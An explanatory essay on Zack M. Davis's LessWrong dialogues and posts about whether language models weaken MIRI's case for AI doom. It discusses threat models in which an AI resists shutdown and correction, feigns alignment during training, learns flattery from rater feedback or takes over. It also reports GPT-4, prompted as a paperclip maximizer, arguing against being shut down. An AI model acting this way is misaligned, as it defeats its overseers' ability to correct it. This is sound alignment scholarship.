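# Zack M. Davis on what language models change in the case for AI doom

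## The argument for doom and how Davis came to question it

Zack M. Davis writes on LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and that hosted much of the early debate about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders hold that a machine far more capable than people would almost certainly kill everyone. They developed most of their arguments before anyone had built a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, Davis has examined how the success of these models affects those arguments. Davis still accepts much of the case about the long run, but doubts that it rules out making AI safe by ordinary engineering in the meantime.

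Davis wrote most of this work as dialogues between two invented characters, Doomimir, who defends MIRI's pessimism, and Simplicia, who finds grounds for hope in how machine learning works in practice. Her hope is prosaic alignment, which means making AI do what people intend by improving ordinary machine-learning methods, without a new theory of intelligence.

### The MIRI-style argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the argument its current form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025. The title states their thesis, but by "it" they mean a superintelligence, a machine better than people at practically every mental task, built with anything like present methods. That qualification matters for everything Davis says about the thesis. Their argument has four steps.

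1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence would understand perfectly well what people value, but understanding a value is not the same as holding it. Doomimir, in Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), compares it to a genie that knows what you want and doesn't care. The goals that people could live with are also a tiny part of the possible ones. In Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024), Doomimir supposes that a survivable future takes 100 bits of information to specify, which makes the chance of hitting it blindly one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. (Doomimir says a trillion trillion trillionth, which is too small by a factor of about a million, though nothing hangs on it.)

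2. A capable agent resists shutdown and correction. Results known as coherence theorems show that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing a utility function, a score U over possible outcomes. Suppose its makers want to replace U with another function, V. If the agent lets them, its later self will work for V, and the future will probably score worse on U. The agent has only U to judge by, so it prefers to block the change. Shutdown looks bad to it for the same reason, and the reasoning goes through for nearly any U.

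3. Training does not install the goal that the trainers have in mind. Nobody writes goals into a modern AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the outputs look right, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as growing an AI rather than crafting one, and many different goals could lie behind the same good-looking outputs. They lean here on human evolution, which selected for offspring and got creatures that use contraception. Doomimir's own picture is an alien whom someone captures and forces to act in a play. She can learn her lines perfectly, and the lines tell the director nothing about whether she plans to revolt after the show.

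4. With a superhuman system, a mistake about goals is fatal. Engineers normally watch a thing fail and then fix it. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would see the fix coming, and it would win the resulting conflict. It need not hate anyone. People, and the things people need to stay alive, are made of matter and energy that it could put to some other use.

Davis explains the shutdown step of the argument in his own voice, rather than through a character, in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026). He describes why researchers thought of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, as desirable but unnatural. The obvious fixes don't seem to work even in theory. For example, you could make the AI unsure what its preferences ought to be and have it ask its makers, but a powerful enough AI might decide that the thorough way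 to get answers is to take its makers' brains apart and work out how they would have answered every possible question.

The four steps show how things could go wrong. The argument that they almost certainly will rests on counting, as Simplicia observes in Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024). There is an astronomical number of possible utility functions, and almost none of them is friendly. This count matters if training leaves the AI's goal more or less open, because the goal is then like a random draw from all those functions, but it stops mattering if training narrows the goal a great deal. Most of Davis's disagreement with MIRI is about which of these is true. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, as summarized in the Alignment Forum post *Sympathy for Both Sides of the Egregious Misalignment Debate*, the AI ends up badly misaligned because nobody has "the foggiest idea how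 to avoid that", which fits this reading. That explanation depends on what people know how to do, so it could in principle stop being true as they learn more.

The alien actress is the weakest part of the pessimist's presentation, at least as a description of existing systems. In a comment on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a reader objected that the analogy assumes GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, contains an agent with private goals behind whatever character the model is playing. On that assumption, the lack of any sign of such an agent shows only that it is still too stupid or too incoherent to act. Doomimir has an answer of sorts in the second dialogue. He says that the analogy concerns almost any sufficiently powerful AI, and that a con man who returns your five dollars may be hoping you will lend him more. The con man illustrates deceptive alignment, in which an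 AI feigns good behaviour during training so that it can pursue other goals later. This is a real possibility, but on Doomimir's account good behaviour in a weak system is no evidence against it, and Simplicia is right to ask what evidence would count.

### Copying intelligence from data

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast corpus. Davis writes the procedure out in a comment on LessWrong. There are many pairs (x, y), where x is a stretch of text and y is what came next. There is a function f(x, ϕ), where ϕ stands for the parameters. Gradient descent changes ϕ a little at a time so as to reduce

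−log P(y | f(x, ϕ)).

This quantity, the loss, is small when the model gave a high probability to the text that actually followed. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Davis calls this curve fitting, and says that fitting a curve to the entire internet turned out to be surprisingly useful because the internet contains so much knowledge about the world and how to reason.

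A language model fresh from pretraining will continue any text in the same style. To turn it into an assistant, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and further training makes the kinds of outputs they rate highly more likely. Developers often also penalize the model for diverging from the pretrained model. This penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes enormous for outputs that the pretrained model would almost never have produced. In the third dialogue, Simplicia relies partly on this penalty to argue that RLHF is not an unrestricted search for whatever people will rate highly.

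Davis's comment defends "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as the things it simulates. A critic had replied that nothing about the training objective would favour simulation. Davis readily concedes the word "simulator", agreeing that the models are predictors and probably don't work by running a simulation forward in time. But Davis maintains that what Janus was describing is important, because the prediction objective "lets us copy intelligence from data, which would have sounded nuts in 2014".

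In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classical worries at length in *Superintelligence*. One chapter sorts future AIs into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out commands; sovereigns, which act on their own in pursuit of broad aims; and tools, which have no aims. Davis points out that language models are none of these. The helpful assistant is a character in the text, distinct from the AI itself. Davis writes that anyone who still says the theorists of 2014 were right about everything, and that capabilities then improved, is "willfully ignoring this shocking empirical development", but adds that we may all die anyway, though perhaps for somewhat different reasons.

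In the older picture, an AI was a planner that searched through possible actions for whatever scored best on its utility function, and there was no reason for the winning plan to resemble anything a person would do. Simplicia recalls in the first dialogue how hopeless this looked to her in 2009, after she had read Steve Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives", an early statement of the shutdown argument. A pretrained model, by contrast, gets its competence largely from the steps people take when they solve problems and write about them. Simplicia's example is SayCan, a system in which a language model turns the remark "I spilled something; can you help?" into instructions for a robot to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it over. No one had to specify in a utility function that a person who has spilled something wants a sponge. She also notes that when models stop resembling people, for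 instance when they get stuck repeating one phrase, they usually stop being useful rather than becoming competent at something sinister.

Doomimir replies that predicting is harder than imitating. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles a text into a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover it. If the training data contained such strings, each followed by its original text, a perfect predictor would have to reverse the hash, which no human can do. The training objective therefore sets no limit at the human level. The example is sound, and Simplicia accepts it for the limiting case. But her point is about what training had produced by 2023, which was a system that knew about sponges but could not crack hashes.

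Davis does not exaggerate the surprise. Some readers take Yudkowsky's early writing as a prediction that neural networks would fail, which Davis thinks is unfair. In his 2008 post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky answered someone who marvelled that neural networks solve problems without anybody knowing how. He did not dispute that they solve problems, but replied that it is bad not to know how your AI works. The 2025 book's complaint about growing minds instead of crafting them is therefore an old one, though the older theory did not account for a mind grown from a record of human thought.

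### Which texts speak for Davis

Four pieces carry the main argument, three of them dialogues.

- *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (October 2023) goes over the whole dispute, from shutdown to evolution.
- *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (February 2024) asks whether training can shape an AI's motives or only its manners. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and a common joke has one behind every polite chatbot.
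- "'Deep Learning' Is Function Approximation" (March 2024) is an essay, and its title is also the claim of the "Simulators" comment.
- *The Standard Analogy* (June 2024) picks up one minute after the second dialogue and takes on evolution as evidence about AI.

Davis wrote both parts of the dialogues, so it is hard to tell which views are Davis's own. Davis addressed this in a later review posted beneath the third dialogue. The series was a way to explore doubts about the orthodox case for pessimism, and the hopeful character, Simplicia, got "the designated idiot character name" to make clear that Davis was not staking a reputation on unorthodox views. But Davis says that in the third dialogue, more than in the other entries, Simplicia represents Davis's own views, "rather than laundering my doubts as just asking questions". By implication, the doubts in the earlier two were also real, but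 Davis was not yet ready to claim them openly.

Davis also clarifies in the review that Simplicia is not claiming that anyone is on track to code a finished moral philosophy for a superintelligence to follow. He suggests that the real disagreement may be over whether some less ambitious target would save part of the future's value, and promises a fourth part on this, "forthcoming March 2026". He also complains about MIRI's recent public messaging. The review is undated, but Davis almost certainly wrote it in December 2025 or January 2026, about a year and a half after the dialogue. That fits both the promised March date and LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, which reached those from 2024 at the end of 2025. *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*, a notice from mid-January 2026, extended the discussion phase.

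The best evidence of Davis's views is what Davis writes without a character, in the comments, the review and the 2026 post on corrigibility. The third dialogue is the next best evidence, because of the review. Simplicia's lines in the first two dialogues are weaker evidence unless Davis repeats them elsewhere. One that Davis does repeat is her remark in the first dialogue that neural networks are "ultimately just curve-fitting", which is almost word for word what Davis says in the "Simulators" comment. Doomimir can express Davis's views too. He tells Simplicia that a blank map does not correspond to a blank territory, meaning that our ignorance of a thing does not leave it undetermined. Davis used the same slogan in an August 2025 email to the journalist Cade Metz, printed in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*.

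In that email, Davis told Metz that one can put subjective probabilities on anything that might happen, including unprecedented events such as AI catastrophes. But Davis gives no probability of doom in the email, the three dialogues, the review or the 2026 post. In the first dialogue, Simplicia makes only what she calls the weak claim that prosaic alignment "isn't obviously necessarily doomed". In the 2026 post, Davis grants "a certain intuitive plausibility" both to the case that AI concepts that fail to match human ones in new situations will kill everybody and to an argument for trusting Claude's moral judgment over that of its makers. Davis clearly does not share MIRI's near-certainty of doom.

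## Where Davis sides with the optimists: training can produce what it aims at

### The counting argument and a clock with 59 hours

The counting argument works only if training leaves an AI's goal almost undetermined. Davis's usual counterexample is a network that learned to add modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock, so 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, Simplicia describes training a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of a language model, on 80% of the possible problems. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 problems, so about 696 stay hidden. Each hidden problem could have any of 59 answers, which makes 59^696, or about 10^1232, ways to fill in the rest. All of them fit the training data perfectly, but the network learns the only one that is correct addition.

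Picking one possibility out of 59^696 takes about 4,100 bits, far more than Doomimir's 100. If counting possibilities reliably predicted what training finds, the addition network would be far less likely than the friendly superintelligence he considers hopeless.

Counting fails here because the possibilities are not equally likely. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia suggests that, to a first approximation, training is like taking a network with random parameters and learning that it happens to fit the data. Write P(f) for the share of random parameter settings that compute the function f. If f fits the data, its probability after training is then

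P(f | data) = P(f) / (the sum of P(g) over every function g that fits the data).

Counting functions amounts to assuming that P is the same for each one. In real networks, simple functions seem to have a much higher P than complicated ones, and addition is simple. Simplicia bases her hope on this inductive bias.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give a similar example with four-digit addition. There are 100 million such problems, and networks trained on only 992 of them solved new ones, although nearly all the functions that fit those 992 get the others wrong. They also describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. These networks had near-perfect training scores but did no better than chance on other examples, and their parameters were usually close to those of good networks.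 So the bad solutions exist, but ordinary training somehow misses them. Belrose and Pope conclude that very little reason remains to worry about scheming AIs. Simplicia doesn't go nearly that far, since she grants that deceptive alignment may become a real problem.

A pessimist can accept all of this and restate the argument in terms of simplicity. If training favors simple functions, it could produce one of the many goals that are simpler than "be helpful in the way people meant". I think this is a better argument than counting alone, but it depends on which functions are simple for a neural network, and we can't determine that by counting utility functions.

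### What the network learned

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked inside networks that had learned addition modulo 59. The networks usually place the numbers around a circle, with the number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and *k* is a whole number. They can then compute the sum in at least two ways.

In the Clock method, the network adds the two angles and reads off the answer. This requires multiplying the inputs together, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. When the researchers held attention constant, the network used what they call the Pizza method instead. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers and checks which line through the centre the midpoint falls on. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 2 and 4, of 1 and 5, and of 7 and 11 all lie on the line from 3 to 9, and each pair sums to 6 modulo 12. The scores that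 the two methods give to a candidate answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza score falls to zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, where all the lines meet. The factor's effect can also be measured. When researchers isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

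The network handles opposite pairs mostly by using several main circles with different values of k, which fail on different pairs. With one circle it got 32.8% of the problems right, and with three it got 91.4%. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia is slightly off in saying that the network instead learns a second circle on which the members of each pair are close together. Zhong and colleagues did find such circles, but they contributed little to the final answers and reached only 16.7% accuracy alone.

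Simplicia's claim is about behaviour, and both kinds of network add correctly. Doomimir could still point out that small changes in the set-up led networks trained on the same data to develop different machinery, but later work makes that difference look smaller. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods are versions of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime like 59 has no such divisors, so the networks use looser groups of numbers. Each neuron responds to one group, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. The number of different circles grows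 only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern across several architectures and both prime and composite moduli.

### Why goodness might be different

Doomimir finds none of this surprising. He says that a well-posed mathematical problem has a consistent solution and the network converged on it, but that this is "definitely, definitely not going to work for 'goodness'". In the third dialogue he even strengthens the arithmetic example, saying he expects that the shortest program that does modular arithmetic correctly on every input up to a googol (10^100) would work above a googol too. He thinks this is true of one task, one test and one way of searching, and doesn't justify assuming that an AI will want what its trainers hoped.

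Simplicia answers that messy tasks can have stable solutions as well. The programs word2vec and FastText turn words into lists of numbers, and their lists look unrelated. But when each word is described by its similarity to a shared set of anchor words, the two systems look very similar. English usage was apparently enough to determine the structure. She also points out that tiny changes to a picture can fool image classifiers. Those changes often involve features that people don't notice but that do help predict the right label, which makes the problem look more fixable than if the errors were random.

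These examples show that training can pin down a task less tidy than arithmetic, but not that goodness is such a task. People agree far more about what counts as an English sentence than about what counts as a good decision. The addition test is also easy because its hidden problems use the same 59 numbers as the training problems, whereas the pessimists worry about situations unlike anything in training.

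Simplicia gives an example of that kind. A game-playing AI learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the AI still went right. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to teach the AI to go for it. Davis concludes that the failure makes sense once you look at the training data, and that fixing it took only a small change to that data. Doomimir asks whether Simplicia could have predicted the failure, and she has no good answer. In a game this hardly matters, because the designers can see the AI run past the coin and try again.

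Language models' mistakes in modular arithmetic are a reason for caution in generalizing from the toy network to large models. The remainder when you divide 1025 by 57 is 56, the largest it could be, but the LessWrong post *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?* discusses language models that answer 59. Its author observes that a person who gave this answer would not understand the operation, whereas the model seems to use a procedure that usually works and occasionally produces nonsense. A commenter reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, rates 8 as the most likely value of 15 modulo 7. Another compares demanding only the number to making a person guess very quickly. That is a fair excuse, and nobody built these models specifically for modular arithmetic. Still, this is the kind of flaw Doomimir has in mind, where a function is right almost everywhere but gives an absurd answer on an input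 nobody thought to check.

### Is deep learning just function approximation?

Davis makes the general case in "'Deep Learning' Is Function Approximation", where he replaces the field's suggestive vocabulary with deliberately dull descriptions. He jokingly renames neural networks "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators" to make the point that words like "training" lead people to imagine a wild animal that may turn on its keeper.

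One of Davis's examples is the program that learned to play Atari games in 2013. It relied on an older technique, Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, a) for taking each action a in each situation s. A table is useless when a ball can be in so many positions that the same situation almost never comes up twice. The researchers replaced the table with a neural network, which can estimate the value of a situation from similar ones. Davis thinks someone who knows this will draw a different lesson from the result than someone who has heard only that a digital brain taught itself to play.

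The essay mainly criticizes a passage in which Yudkowsky warns that training on an exact loss function does not create an "explicit internal representation of the loss function" that the AI keeps pursuing in new environments. Davis agrees that it doesn't, but asks why anyone would want such a representation. If you fit a straight line to points by minimizing the squared error, the line has no desire to minimize squared errors. The loss only determines how the choice of line depends on the points, so it makes no sense to ask what a loss function implies without specifying the data.

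I think Davis is right about the line, but this answers only part of Yudkowsky's warning, which also covered new environments. A line that fits well between 0 and 10 may be badly wrong at 1,000. A commenter on the essay argues that any prediction about new inputs needs some account of which functions count as simple, and that no one has a satisfactory one. For example, a rule might depend on whether a few hidden positions in a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s, with a little noise added. A tiny circuit can compute this rule, but networks do very badly at finding it. Yet networks learned to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem scientists had failed to solve for decades. If a model someday did something that killed everyone, the commenter writes, we could only say "so power-seeking was simpler after all".

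This is a serious gap in Davis's case, but it also weakens confident pessimism, since pessimists would need the same missing theory to show that training favours bad goals. Davis also concedes that "function" is such a general word that a function approximator could contain an agent, but guesses that the danger would come from people deliberately building agents with networks as parts. A system that searches for whatever actions raise a bank account's balance, for example, will discover theft and fraud if they work, and its network will have generalized exactly as expected. In Davis's words, "you're approximating the wrong function and get what you measure".

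### Evolution, dogs and hens

The pessimists' main evidence that training misses its target is evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is ice cream. He points out that people came to prefer it even though it did not exist in the ancestral environment and lacks nutrients that their ancestors' food reliably supplied. It resembles what used to be scarce, such as sugar, salt and fat, but people can like it even when a substitute replaces the sugar.

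Davis accepts the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent. Evolved creatures behave in ways that helped their ancestors reproduce, and trained networks have features that reduced the loss in training. But Davis rejects the idea that AI developers are in the same position as evolution. No one was trying to make humans who maximize their genetic fitness, whereas developers choose both the optimization method and the data, which in the analogy means designing the ancestral environment. Simplicia adds that human behaviour carried over from that environment fairly well. People ate, had sex, made friends and told stories then, and they still do.

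Doomimir objects that the outcome of human evolution looks good to Simplicia only because she is human. Condoms are a catastrophe by the standard of reproductive fitness, and AIs may satisfy their own odd drives in ways that are just as catastrophic for us. Simplicia admits that this could happen. Her better reply comes in *The Standard Analogy*, where she says that aliens who had studied early humans could have predicted that civilized ones would care about sex, sugar and fun. I find it plausible that the aliens could have predicted a taste for sugar, but much less plausible that they could have predicted a frozen dessert made with a sugar substitute, and an engineer may need predictions that specific.

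In the review beneath the third dialogue, Davis argues that selective breeding is the better comparison, and credits the point to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Breeders have a goal and can check their progress, which is how they produced loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Simplicia expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness would still be roughly friendly when they became smarter than us, though nobody has tried this. She also thinks deep learning should work better than breeding, because breeding can only work with traits the animals already have, whereas training starts from a blank network.

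But breeding can also go wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of limiting their breeding. Breeding from the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. Doomimir takes these cases to show that the results of optimization can surprise whoever runs it. Simplicia agrees but adds that they surprise people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for, since eating larvae does make a population smaller and a hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours by pecking them.

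The hen example seems to me to support Simplicia's view that such failures are intelligible and Doomimir's view that people don't foresee them. A farmer who gets vicious hens can change the breeding rule and start again. This is normal engineering, but it works only while the failures are survivable, so the breeding analogy can't rebut the claim that a superintelligence would allow no second attempt.

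Davis also argues that pretraining gives a model more information than evolution gave humans. Evolution provided what machine-learning researchers call a sparse reward. It favored genes that spread but gave no guidance about how to spread, so whatever drives happened to work in the ancestral environment survived. Pretraining provides a target for every piece of text, billions of times over. As Simplicia puts it, "dense supervision tightly constrains the solutions that are found". That seems right for situations the training data cover. But the dense supervision is about which words come next, and a model that acts on its own for days will meet many situations in which there is no text to copy.

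### A little reinforcement

Doomimir objects to the praise of pretraining because developers then immediately apply reinforcement learning. Simplicia says she would be terrified if they used unlimited computing power to search for the simplest program that got people to press a reward button most often. A weak program might behave well, but a strong one would trick people into pressing the button or seize it. She sees RLHF as different because it strengthens kinds of output that have already earned reward, often under the Kullback–Leibler penalty.

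The effect of the penalty is easy to calculate. Let p(y) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to an output y, r(y) the reward for it, and β the weight of the penalty. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty gives each output a probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

An output the pretrained model would produce once in a trillion attempts therefore needs about 28β more reward to become as likely as one it would produce almost every time. A strange plan for seizing the reward button would presumably be at least that unlikely before reinforcement. Simplicia concludes that if most of the model's ability comes from pretraining, which copies how people solve problems, a little reinforcement to steer the result isn't dangerous in the way the brute-force search would be.

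The formula also implies that the penalty protects against alien behaviour much better than against familiar human vices. Flattery, bluffing and lying are common in human writing, so p(y) is not small for them, and a modest reward will make the model produce them.

Doomimir objects that raters make mistakes, and that training on their approval teaches an AI to model the raters instead of being good. Simplicia responds with a 2017 result by Rolnick and colleagues, who found that a network can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided that the right label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. For example, if the twenty noisy labels fall evenly on the ten digits, each wrong digit gets two labels and the right digit gets three, so with enough examples the right digit reliably gets the most labels. She asks why biased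 human ratings wouldn't likewise cause only a slight loss of performance.

Her proviso excludes systematic error, which is what Doomimir is talking about. If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a true one, the wrong label is the most common one, and with more data the network will only learn that preference more accurately. By the reasoning of Davis's own bank-account example, it will then have learned the wrong function very well. That doesn't imply that everyone dies, because a model that copies its raters' weakness for flattery might merely be annoying. But the digits example is no reason to expect the harm to be small.

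Davis's reassurance also depends on the amount of reinforcement, so his 2024 argument is weaker for recent "reasoning" models than it was for GPT-4. In June 2024, Simplicia described using "a little bit" of reinforcement learning to steer a model, and contrasted this with a system whose main abilities came directly from reinforcement learning. Developers have since moved towards the second case. OpenAI's o1, released that September, was the first of many reasoning models that learn by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 this way at the scale of pretraining. Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model learns at each stage, since a pass or fail at the end of a long attempt provides at most one bit of information. But such a reward is sparse, and Davis himself uses sparse reward to explain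 why evolution's results were so surprising.

In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia says that people can predict how different training set-ups will generalize and choose among them. She never says that any set-up will do, and she admits that she has no complete theory of how this works. Heavier use of reinforcement learning makes this gap in her theory matter more, because a model that finds its own way to a checkable answer is less constrained by human text to follow the steps a person would take.

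## What Davis grants the pessimists about more powerful systems

Simplicia's hope depends on AI systems getting most of their ability by copying people. Davis accepts much of the MIRI-style argument about AI far more powerful than these systems.

In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia accepts the orthogonality thesis, so she doesn't expect an AI to become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. If its goals turn out well, she thinks that will be because of how people trained it.

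She also grants that the coherence theorems suggest "the superintelligence at the end of time" will have a utility function, and that an AI's ordinary obedience should therefore break down at some point before then. Her example in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* is a servant with magical powers of mind control who enjoys being bossed around. The servant might well use its powers to make her bossier than she would otherwise be, so that it still followed every order but also controlled what she ordered.

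Davis went further in a comment beneath the third dialogue, written in Simplicia's voice. Simplicia calls the completeness axiom reasonable. Under this axiom, which the best-known coherence theorem assumes, an agent faced with any two outcomes either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Simplicia also expects that in the long run superintelligent agents will get what they want, as a side effect destroying whatever they don't want, which is very close to the last step of the case for doom.

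In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia says deceptive alignment is "potentially a real problem at some point", but she asks Doomimir to set it aside and explain what risk would remain. He refuses because he doesn't regard deception as a separate defect that engineers could remove. People who put out poisoned ant bait don't think of themselves as deceiving ants. They use it because they want the ants gone and it works. An AI could likewise mislead people by emitting whatever words served its plans. Simplicia has no real answer to this, so her case for hope depends on deception staying rare or detectable in the systems that matter.

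She worries more about people training the wrong thing by mistake. The two characters agree to call this "malgeneralization", since the network may generalize correctly from its data and still do something nobody wanted. Her everyday example is the personality of Anthropic's AI, Claude, which she finds preachy and condescending. She traces it to the training method, in which another language model rated Claude's answers against a list of principles the company had written. The result annoys her but doesn't surprise her. She is nervous about Claude's successors filling every productive job during explosive economic growth, because she thinks people who hand over more and more of their thinking will eventually lose the ability to correct course.

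Davis repeats this last concession in his own voice in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*: "Once you surrender agency to the machines, you don't get it back". His reason is partly political. He argues that elections used to be a proxy for who would win a civil war. If people no longer have any military value, an AI that holds power can consult them, but nothing forces it to.

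In the same post, Davis makes a concession that weakens the case for learning from human data. Anthropic shapes Claude's character with a document it calls a constitution, in which it asks Claude to accept human oversight. Davis doubts that training can produce corrigibility in the strong sense, because people are not deeply corrigible to anyone. Children disobey their parents, and even the story of Abraham and Isaac stops short of the killing. A model can't copy from its training text a property that "doesn't already exist in our world". Copying people may produce an AI that cooperates with those who cooperate with it, and Davis thinks Anthropic is relying on this, which is why so much of the document sounds to Davis like begging. Davis calls the approach reasonable under the circumstances and has nothing better to offer, but wants the document to put more emphasis on corrigibility. Davis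 wants Claude to argue when it thinks people are wrong, but not to feel free to refuse if it fails to convince them.

### Useful work before the end of time

Davis reconciles these concessions with hope by arguing that AI could do a lot of useful thinking before superintelligence arrives. In the comment on coherence, Simplicia says she isn't really doubting the classical long-run story, but that the long run is "far away" in subjective time, even if it isn't by the calendar. Subjective time here means something like the amount of thinking that gets done. If AI systems do a century's worth of research in three years, the end of those three years is a century away in subjective time. Useful thinking by AI before anyone builds the superintelligence "whose utility function has to be exactly right" changes what people should do now, and perhaps which superintelligence they end up with.

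She gives a rough picture of this in the first dialogue, where she says that an army of cheap alien actresses with IQs of 140 who stay in character would already be "a game-changer". She adds that they could help take over the world and put it under surveillance, if that were the only way to prevent unfriendlier AI.

Doomimir thinks this plan already gives up control of the world, because an AI that can predict the outcomes of its actions can choose among them. The future then depends on the AI's preferences, even if each early step looks like following orders or asking a clarifying question. He also rejects using a dangerous search while it is still weak. If a process would look for ways to kill you given unlimited computing power, he argues, you shouldn't run it with less and hope it doesn't get that far. He wants "unity of will", an AI that is on your side however powerful it becomes.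 Simplicia replies that you get unity of will by pretraining on a vast record of how people do things.

Simplicia's argument depends on a gap between the point where AI becomes very useful and the point where its obedience fails. She is right that the coherence theorems don't establish when that failure comes, under what conditions, or in what kinds of systems, but she doesn't establish it either, and Doomimir insists that trouble starts well before the end of time. Useful AI workers can also speed up AI research, which uses up the subjective time she is counting on. The plan works best if a good part of their effort goes into safety and people can check the results.

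One way to make the gap longer is to pause development. A commenter on *The Standard Analogy* agreed with Simplicia that the problem might be forgiving, but argued that humanity should find out before building the system rather than play "logical Russian roulette". Davis replied as Simplicia that she doesn't think of humanity as an agent that can decide to stop. The world's most powerful people might arrange a pause, and "That might be a good idea!", but she isn't one of them and treats it as outside her control. Incremental progress on alignment, she said, needs no coordination. This is a fair account of what one engineer can do, but a reckless developer can also act without coordination, and careful work elsewhere helps only if that developer adopts it.

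### The assistant that agrees to be shut down

The first dialogue begins with a conversation Simplicia has just had with GPT-4, which was playing an obedient assistant. She tells it she needs to shut it down to adjust its goals and asks whether that is OK, and it agrees. When she points out that the adjustment would be bad for its current goals, it says this isn't a problem.

To check whether GPT-4 was simply too stupid to see why an agent would resist being shut down, Simplicia changes its instructions so that it plays an AI that maximizes paperclips. It then seems to understand the case against being shut down very well. Doomimir suspects that it is repeating old discussions of paperclip-maximizing AIs, which were surely in its training data, but Simplicia has already tried a nonsense word in place of "paperclips", with much the same result. When she tells it to be an obsessive pizza chef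 and asks whether it minds having the oven off for a week, it answers that it does. So the model can reason about what a goal requires, but it also obeys when told to, and she thinks it could get much smarter and still obey.

Here Doomimir brings in his captive alien actress, whose obedient lines don't reveal her plans. Simplicia replies that the alien was an animal with drives before anyone captured her, and that she learns her lines because she has worked out that she will be punished otherwise. A language model's training includes nothing like that earlier life. "Language models aren't an agent that *has* a model", Simplicia says in the second dialogue. "The model is the model."

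Doomimir replies that Simplicia's point holds only "for now". He expects powerful systems to rely on a general search procedure that can be pointed at any goal, and he expects further training to push them in that direction. Simplicia has a good objection to comparing GPT-4 to an actress, but it doesn't rule out his forecast, because training can create a goal that wasn't there at the start.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection to the transcript in a comment on the dialogue. He pointed out that nobody in it tries to shut anything down. A user who wanted to stop the model would press a button or kill the process on the server, not type a polite question. The model produced words about shutdown, he said, and Simplicia treated them as if they were actual shutdown behavior. Wentworth compared this to people's reactions to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot whose users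 read a great deal into its replies.

He also described a test that he would accept. The tester would use a system that makes and carries out plans with a language model, and would put an instruction to be obedient and corrigible in every prompt. The tester would give the system a task, pause it partway, and insert the observation that the user is trying to shut it down. The system would pass if it formed a plan to allow the shutdown and followed it. Wentworth expected such a system to pass, but he didn't think this would matter much because he expected systems of this type to be unable to compete even with people. That expectation now looks wrong, since agents built around language models do a great deal of professional programming.

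Another commenter proposed a simpler test: giving the model a command called "shutdown", described as irrevocably deleting the model, and telling it to shut itself down. The command does nothing, but the model can't know that. The commenter added that many products won't have a separate off switch within the user's reach. A robot butler or a program in a distant data centre may have to stop because someone asks it to, in which case its response to words is part of how shutdown works. Simplicia had similarly noted in the dialogue that you could connect GPT-4's output to a command line and let it actually turn itself off. That answers Wentworth's objection in principle, but the transcript alone shows only what GPT-4 says about shutdown.

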